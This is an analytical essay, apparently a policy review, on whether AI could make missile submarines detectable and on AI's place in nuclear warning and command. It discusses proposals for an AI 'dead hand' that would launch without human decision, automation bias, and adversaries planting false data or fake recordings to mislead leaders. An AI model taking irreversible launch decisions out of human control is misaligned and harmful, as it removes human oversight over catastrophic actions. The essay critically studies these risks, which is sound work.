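In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection. Sanchez calls the gains "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Rivals would still find such gains hard to see, because a navy could install better software on ships and sensors it already has. By Chyba's reasoning, such secrecy encourages rivals to plan for the worst.

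### The case for transparent oceans

Others expect much faster change. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, argues in *The Standstill Conundrum* that new sensors and analysis of very large data sets may expose both mobile missiles and submarines. If so, a state would no longer be sure it could retaliate after a first strike.

A 2025 article from City St George's, University of London, describes how missile submarines might be found. Swarms of drones could carry quantum sensors able to detect a steel hull tens of kilometres away. Equipment attached to undersea internet cables could turn the cables into vibration sensors. The article, also published in the UK Defence Journal, suggests that by the 2030s the oceans may be as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar.

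The magnetic range is several times greater than Fetter and Sankaran's upper estimate of 10 kilometres. The difference may be partly due to different assumptions about the hull. Navies treat submarines to weaken their magnetic fields, and analysts commonly assume that this removes 95% to 99% of the field. An untreated hull would have a field 20 to 100 times as strong and could be detected about three to five times as far away. Tens of kilometres may therefore be realistic for an untreated steel hull but not for a modern missile submarine.

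Chris McGuire, a former American official who worked on nuclear weapons and later on AI, makes a broader argument in *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk interview. He says navies will need much less signal to find a submarine because AI's whole advantage is separating signal from noise. He would still build the new Columbia-class missile submarines, but does not think the United States can count on them staying hidden even for the next five to ten years. The United States buys submarines to last for decades, so even a modest chance that he is right matters. But McGuire does not identify a signal that would reach a sensor from a slow, deep submarine in the open ocean, and his forecast depends on great improvements in sensors as well as software.

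Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, have a different reason to doubt that AI will soon end nuclear deterrence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they argue that as long as deterrence lasts, even a large lead in AI will not let one nuclear power dominate another. An attacker would have to find every submarine and every land-based missile at the same moment. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could be disastrous. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system that claimed to have located all of China's nuclear weapons.

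Winter-Levy accepts that AI might lead to detection methods nobody has foreseen. He also notes that from the 1960s to the 1980s the United States was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. A sudden advance could make such tracking possible again until rivals adapted. The argument therefore depends partly on AI progress being slow enough for other states to respond.

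### How AI could help submarines hide

Submarines and the forces that protect them can use the same technologies. Decoys can already play recordings of a submarine, and generative AI could produce more varied and convincing sounds. Stefanick expects this to be an improvement rather than a revolution, because recordings already work fairly well. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that a navy could release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys for every missile submarine. Asia Times, which also carried the City St George's article, mentions decoy drones and a prediction that submarines will operate deeper and more slowly.

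AI may help Russia and China most in their own bastions. They can leave sensors there for years, learn the normal background noise and train programs on the known movements of their own ships. An American attack submarine that enters has much less data about those waters. Better sonar processing can also help a missile submarine detect a vessel following it.

### Does the contrast with land still hold?

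American submarines are still harder to find than road-mobile missiles. Radar satellites can detect a launcher on a road, but to find a submarine in the open ocean, a navy first needs a sensor close enough to record a signal from it.

Russian and Chinese submarines depend more on protection close to home, and they are getting quieter. Stefanick cites an American general who told Congress in 2021 that Russia's newest submarines were nearly as quiet as American ones. Chinese submarines are harder to assess, but a retired US Navy intelligence officer warned in 2018 that they were quiet enough that the United States could not be sure of finding them once a crisis had begun.

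Even a poor ability to find these submarines could damage crisis stability. In a conventional war, American forces hunting Chinese attack submarines might come close to missile submarines in the same waters, and Chinese leaders could mistake this for preparation for a first strike. Stefanick quotes a proposal to reduce the danger by limiting anti-submarine operations against Chinese missile submarines, though this would give up some of America's conventional advantage.

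Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official interviewed alongside McGuire, does not think AI is close to making the oceans transparent. But he says even a 10% increase in the risk to American submarines might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. He suggests that rivals might agree in calmer times to leave each other's missile submarines alone, but he doubts the United States would give up the ability to find them, because its war plans include attacks on enemy nuclear forces.

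## Decision time and automation in nuclear command

A missile submarine that no enemy can find still cannot retaliate unless its crew receives an order. Before that, sensors must detect the attack, officers must judge whether the warning is real, and a national leader must choose a response. An attacker might therefore try to paralyse the people and communications that control nuclear forces instead of hunting for every weapon. Chyba worries that governments will use AI to speed up these decisions, or come to depend on it when making them.

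### How long leaders have

The time available for a decision depends mainly on where the attacker launches from. A missile attack on the United States from another continent would take about thirty minutes. Li gives a flight time of 14 minutes for a submarine-launched missile travelling 4,000 kilometres, and Chyba and Legvold put the shortest submarine-launched flights at six to ten minutes.

Leaders get only part of a missile's flight time to decide how to respond. Suppose that in a 14-minute attack, analysts need four minutes to confirm the launch, and the armed forces need three to pass on an order and fire. That leaves the leader seven minutes to decide. In a six-minute attack, the same steps would leave no time. These limits matter most to a leader who wants to fire before the enemy's warheads arrive. A leader who is confident that enough submarines and enough of the chain of command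 will survive can wait.

Chyba doubts that speed is the real problem with hypersonic glide vehicles, which have raised fears of even shorter warning. A rocket lifts the glider into the upper atmosphere, and it then manoeuvres towards its target without power. "Hypersonic" means faster than five times the speed of sound, but ballistic warheads already re-enter the atmosphere at up to 24 times the speed of sound. Li's submarine-launched missile averages about 17,000 km/h over its 4,000 kilometres. A glider averaging ten times the speed of sound, or about 12,000 km/h, would be slower, taking 20 minutes to cover the same distance.

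Gliders fly lower than ballistic warheads, so ground-based radars detect them later. Dean Wilkening, a defence analyst whom Chyba cites, argues that their manoeuvrability could also conceal the target until the last few minutes. If the United States fired conventional gliders at a conventional base in China, Chinese leaders might fear for their nuclear forces and launch while the gliders were still in the air. Joshua Pollack, editor of the *Nonproliferation Review*, reports that the mere expectation of having less time to decide has encouraged the Chinese military to discuss keeping its forces on higher alert.

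### Blinding the warning system

An attack on early-warning satellites would leave leaders with less time and poorer information. American warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear missiles, so the purpose of an attack on them could be misread. Chyba discusses a scenario from James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, in which China attacks these satellites during a conventional war to help its conventional missiles get past American defences in East Asia. Washington might think that China was trying to blind it before a nuclear strike.

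The prospect of quick replacement might persuade China that the satellites were not worth attacking. But Chyba points out that if China did attack them, a replacement that took hours would come too late to help American leaders. Even thirty minutes would be too long if the next attack came from a submarine near the coast.

### An American "dead hand"

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, deterrence scholars with the US Air Force, proposed a more radical response to shrinking warning times. Chyba explains that they feared Russia's Avangard glider and a planned nuclear-armed underwater drone could leave the United States too little time to respond. They did not expect arms control to help, because a treaty on hypersonic weapons would need several countries to agree. They concluded that the United States might need an AI system "with predetermined response decisions" that would detect an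 attack, decide what to do and direct the nuclear forces.

Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that this resembled the Soviet Union's "dead hand", also known as Perimeter. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write that once someone had switched the system on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no working communications link to the Soviet leadership, it gave launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

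Dead Hand waited for a nuclear explosion and left the launch to a person, so a false radar warning could not have set it off. It may even have helped Soviet leaders wait out an uncertain warning, since they could expect retaliation even if they died. An American system designed to cope with short decision times, by contrast, would probably have to act before any explosion, on warning data that might be wrong.

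Chyba grants that Lowther and McGiffin want to protect stability, but objects that they would put weapons capable of ending civilisation under the control of an AI. He thinks such a system, facing the new Russian weapons, would probably be prone to Perrow's normal accidents. The usual safety measures may not prevent these and can make matters worse, because each backup or alarm adds a part that can interact with the rest. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading systems drove down the American stock market within minutes, but the market could recover, whereas a nuclear strike cannot be reversed.

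Perrow's theory does not give the probability of an accident, so Chyba has not shown that an automated system would make more mistakes than people would under the same pressure. But the proposal is also weak because American submarines are likely to survive a first strike, so the United States does not need to fire within minutes to retaliate. The leadership and its communications might not survive, but a government can protect those without letting a computer decide whether to fire.

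### Decisions at machine speed

Chyba's wider scenario, in which humans could still make the launch decision, combines satellite tracking of mobile missiles, hypersonic weapons that could hit them and attacks on the satellites, a mixture he calls "a dangerous brew". In a conventional war, both sides would have ordinary military reasons to use many of these weapons, so neither could be sure what the other intended. AI would also let each side act faster, and neither could risk being slower than the other, so they might end up making decisions at "machine speed".

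Military planners say a person is "in the loop" if a system needs that person's approval to act, and "on the loop" if the person can only step in to stop it. Chyba doubts that either arrangement is enough. AI would process and present more data than anyone could check, which could lead to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output in place of their own judgement. Leaders might feel they had no choice but to trust the AI.

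On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that it was a computer error and did not pass the warning on. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that the next person in that position may trust the machine. They also describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their suspicions. Its biased results contributed to a scare the same year, in which the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

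In a 2025 article on Ukraine, Chyba warns that ballistic missiles and other hypersonic technologies will leave heads of state very little time at the threshold of nuclear war. He adds that the United States, Russia and China now all have "personalist" governments to varying degrees, whose actions are hard for rivals to predict because they depend heavily on what one person thinks. The article does not cover AI or the survivability of nuclear forces, but it does discuss the people who would have to question a machine's advice.

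He also cites a study by Jeffrey Friedman of more than 63,000 judgements by almost 1,900 national security officials from NATO allies and partners. When the officials said they were 100% certain that a statement was true, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Overconfident officials might ignore a machine's output if it conflicted with their own judgement, which is the opposite of automation bias. Output that matched their judgement would make them even harder to correct.

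Chyba recommends giving leaders advisers who know the adversary well. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, helped John F. Kennedy interpret the Soviet leader's messages and motives. That crisis lasted thirteen days, and an adviser could do much less if a leader had only ten minutes to decide.

### Could AI give leaders more time?

AI might also reduce the pressure on leaders. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists on behalf of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation. Interviewees often said that AI could improve warning by combining data from more sensors, recognising patterns faster than people can and reducing false alarms. If AI cut the time needed to confirm the 14-minute attack from four minutes to one, the leader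 would have ten minutes to decide instead of seven. The interviews show what experts consider possible, but Shaw and colleagues do not report how many held each view.

Developers would have to train such a system largely on artificial data, because nobody has launched a large nuclear attack. To guard against errors, Shaw and colleagues suggest having several different AI models vote on whether an attack is under way. If each of three models raises a false alarm in 1% of tests and their errors are independent, two or more will raise a false alarm in the same test only about 0.03% of the time. But the models may well make the same errors if they were trained on the same artificial data or use the same sensors.

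In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin gives an example from November 1979, when a training tape ended up in a live American warning computer. A realistic training tape contains the same sensor data as a real attack, so Lin thinks an AI judging from those data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, and three AIs would probably have agreed. Someone had to look beyond the sensor data to recognise the mistake.

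Better warning systems could also make people less careful. Suppose an old system produces ten false alarms and officers catch nine of them. A new system produces only four, but the officers have learned to trust it and catch three. One false alarm gets through in each case. If the officers caught only two of the four, two would get through, and the more accurate system would be more dangerous.

### What human control covers

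In 2020 Chyba and Legvold accepted that armed forces would increasingly use AI to interpret data, but recommended that governments not let it "enter or creep into" decisions on using nuclear weapons, whether deliberately or by accident. They also urged the United States to make its early warning, command and communications more resilient, so that an attack on them would achieve less and be less likely to escalate. Like Chyba in his own essay, they called for talks on escalation, in their case between the United States, Russia and China. Most contributors to their *Daedalus* issue agreed on the need for talks, but only one or a few had made the recommendations on AI and resilience.

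Governments have since made several promises about human control, but these cover different parts of the process:

- **The decision.** In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **Carrying it out.** Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 says that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.
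- **The information behind it.** The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" such a decision. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar promise that year.

Russia, whose Soviet predecessor built Dead Hand, is not a party to any of these promises.

A promise to keep only the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control would still allow the analysis behind it to be automated. Lin imagines a fully automated system that collects the sensor data, analyses them and gives the leader a high-confidence recommendation. A human would still be in the loop, but would have no other information to base a decision on. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", which at least raise the question of what the person is supposed to do.

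Since nobody could verify a treaty on such software, Lin wants states to limit their own use of it. He considers an application less risky if mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the results and can check them against known facts, and the rest of the system works without AI. Predicting when a missile part will need replacing meets most of these conditions, while recommending a response in a crisis meets few. Lin also points out that a state's choice of weapons affects the risk, because a country without vulnerable silo-based missiles would have less reason to launch on warning, so a false alarm would be less dangerous.

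In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, was more concerned about AI outside the formal command system. He saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision-making, but thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many conventional sensors and intelligence networks can feed information into them. One model's mistake could become another's input and eventually reach leaders who did not know that AI had played any part, which is the creep that Chyba and Legvold warned about.

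Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. In 2025 he considered language models too unreliable for such work. They have improved a great deal since, which makes disclosure more important because more analysts will be tempted to use them. American commanders already want AI to speed up their decisions. Shanahan quotes Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority.

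An enemy could also deceive leaders. Shaw and colleagues' interviewees, who included Lin, described fake recordings of trusted advisers and false data planted in the systems that leaders rely on. An American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, might then make "good decisions based on bad information". One interviewee warned that a polished briefing written by AI could lead a president to assume that staff had weighed the evidence carefully.

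### Automation as a threat

Lin writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons, which seems to conflict with Lowther and McGiffin's article. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that a government might be tempted to give a computer that decision to frighten its opponents. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. The prospect of retaliation would not deter a computer unless someone had programmed it to take retaliation into account, so automation could make the threat more believable.

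Their 2025 paper describes three experiments that tested this idea. British participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. They then read that Vladimir Putin had explicitly threatened a nuclear response. In one version Putin kept control of the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Members of the public saw one version, and members of Parliament (MPs) saw both in random order.

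| Participants | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely if NATO crossed the line? | Did it make people less willing to cross the line? | Did it make accidental use seem more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes; 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% | Yes, by over 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | No significant difference | Yes |
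| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | Yes; support for crossing it was about 9 points lower | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

Schwartz and Horowitz stated in the first experiment that a computer would make the final decision, but removed this sentence from the later experiments because it might have exaggerated the effect. MPs were more willing to back down even though they did not think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less sure of their estimates or thought automation would make retreat easier to justify to voters.

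Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and advise NATO countries not to automate their own launches. Participants in their scenario read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and that the automated system was on, which removed one of the main obstacles to such a threat. A real government would find this hard to prove because it would be unlikely to show its software to an enemy and would have good reason to bluff.

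The experiments nevertheless show a limit to Chyba's objection to automation. The risk of a normal accident may not deter a government that wants to frighten its rivals, because it may find that risk useful. Chyba himself noted in 2025 that nuclear deterrence works partly through what Thomas Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance".

Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding international ban on automated launch, which would go further than the informal understanding between Washington and Beijing, though they concede that a ban might be impossible to verify. They also recommend making second-strike forces more secure, since a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has the most reason to build a system like Dead Hand. More secure forces would do less to restrain a government that wanted automation for blackmail.
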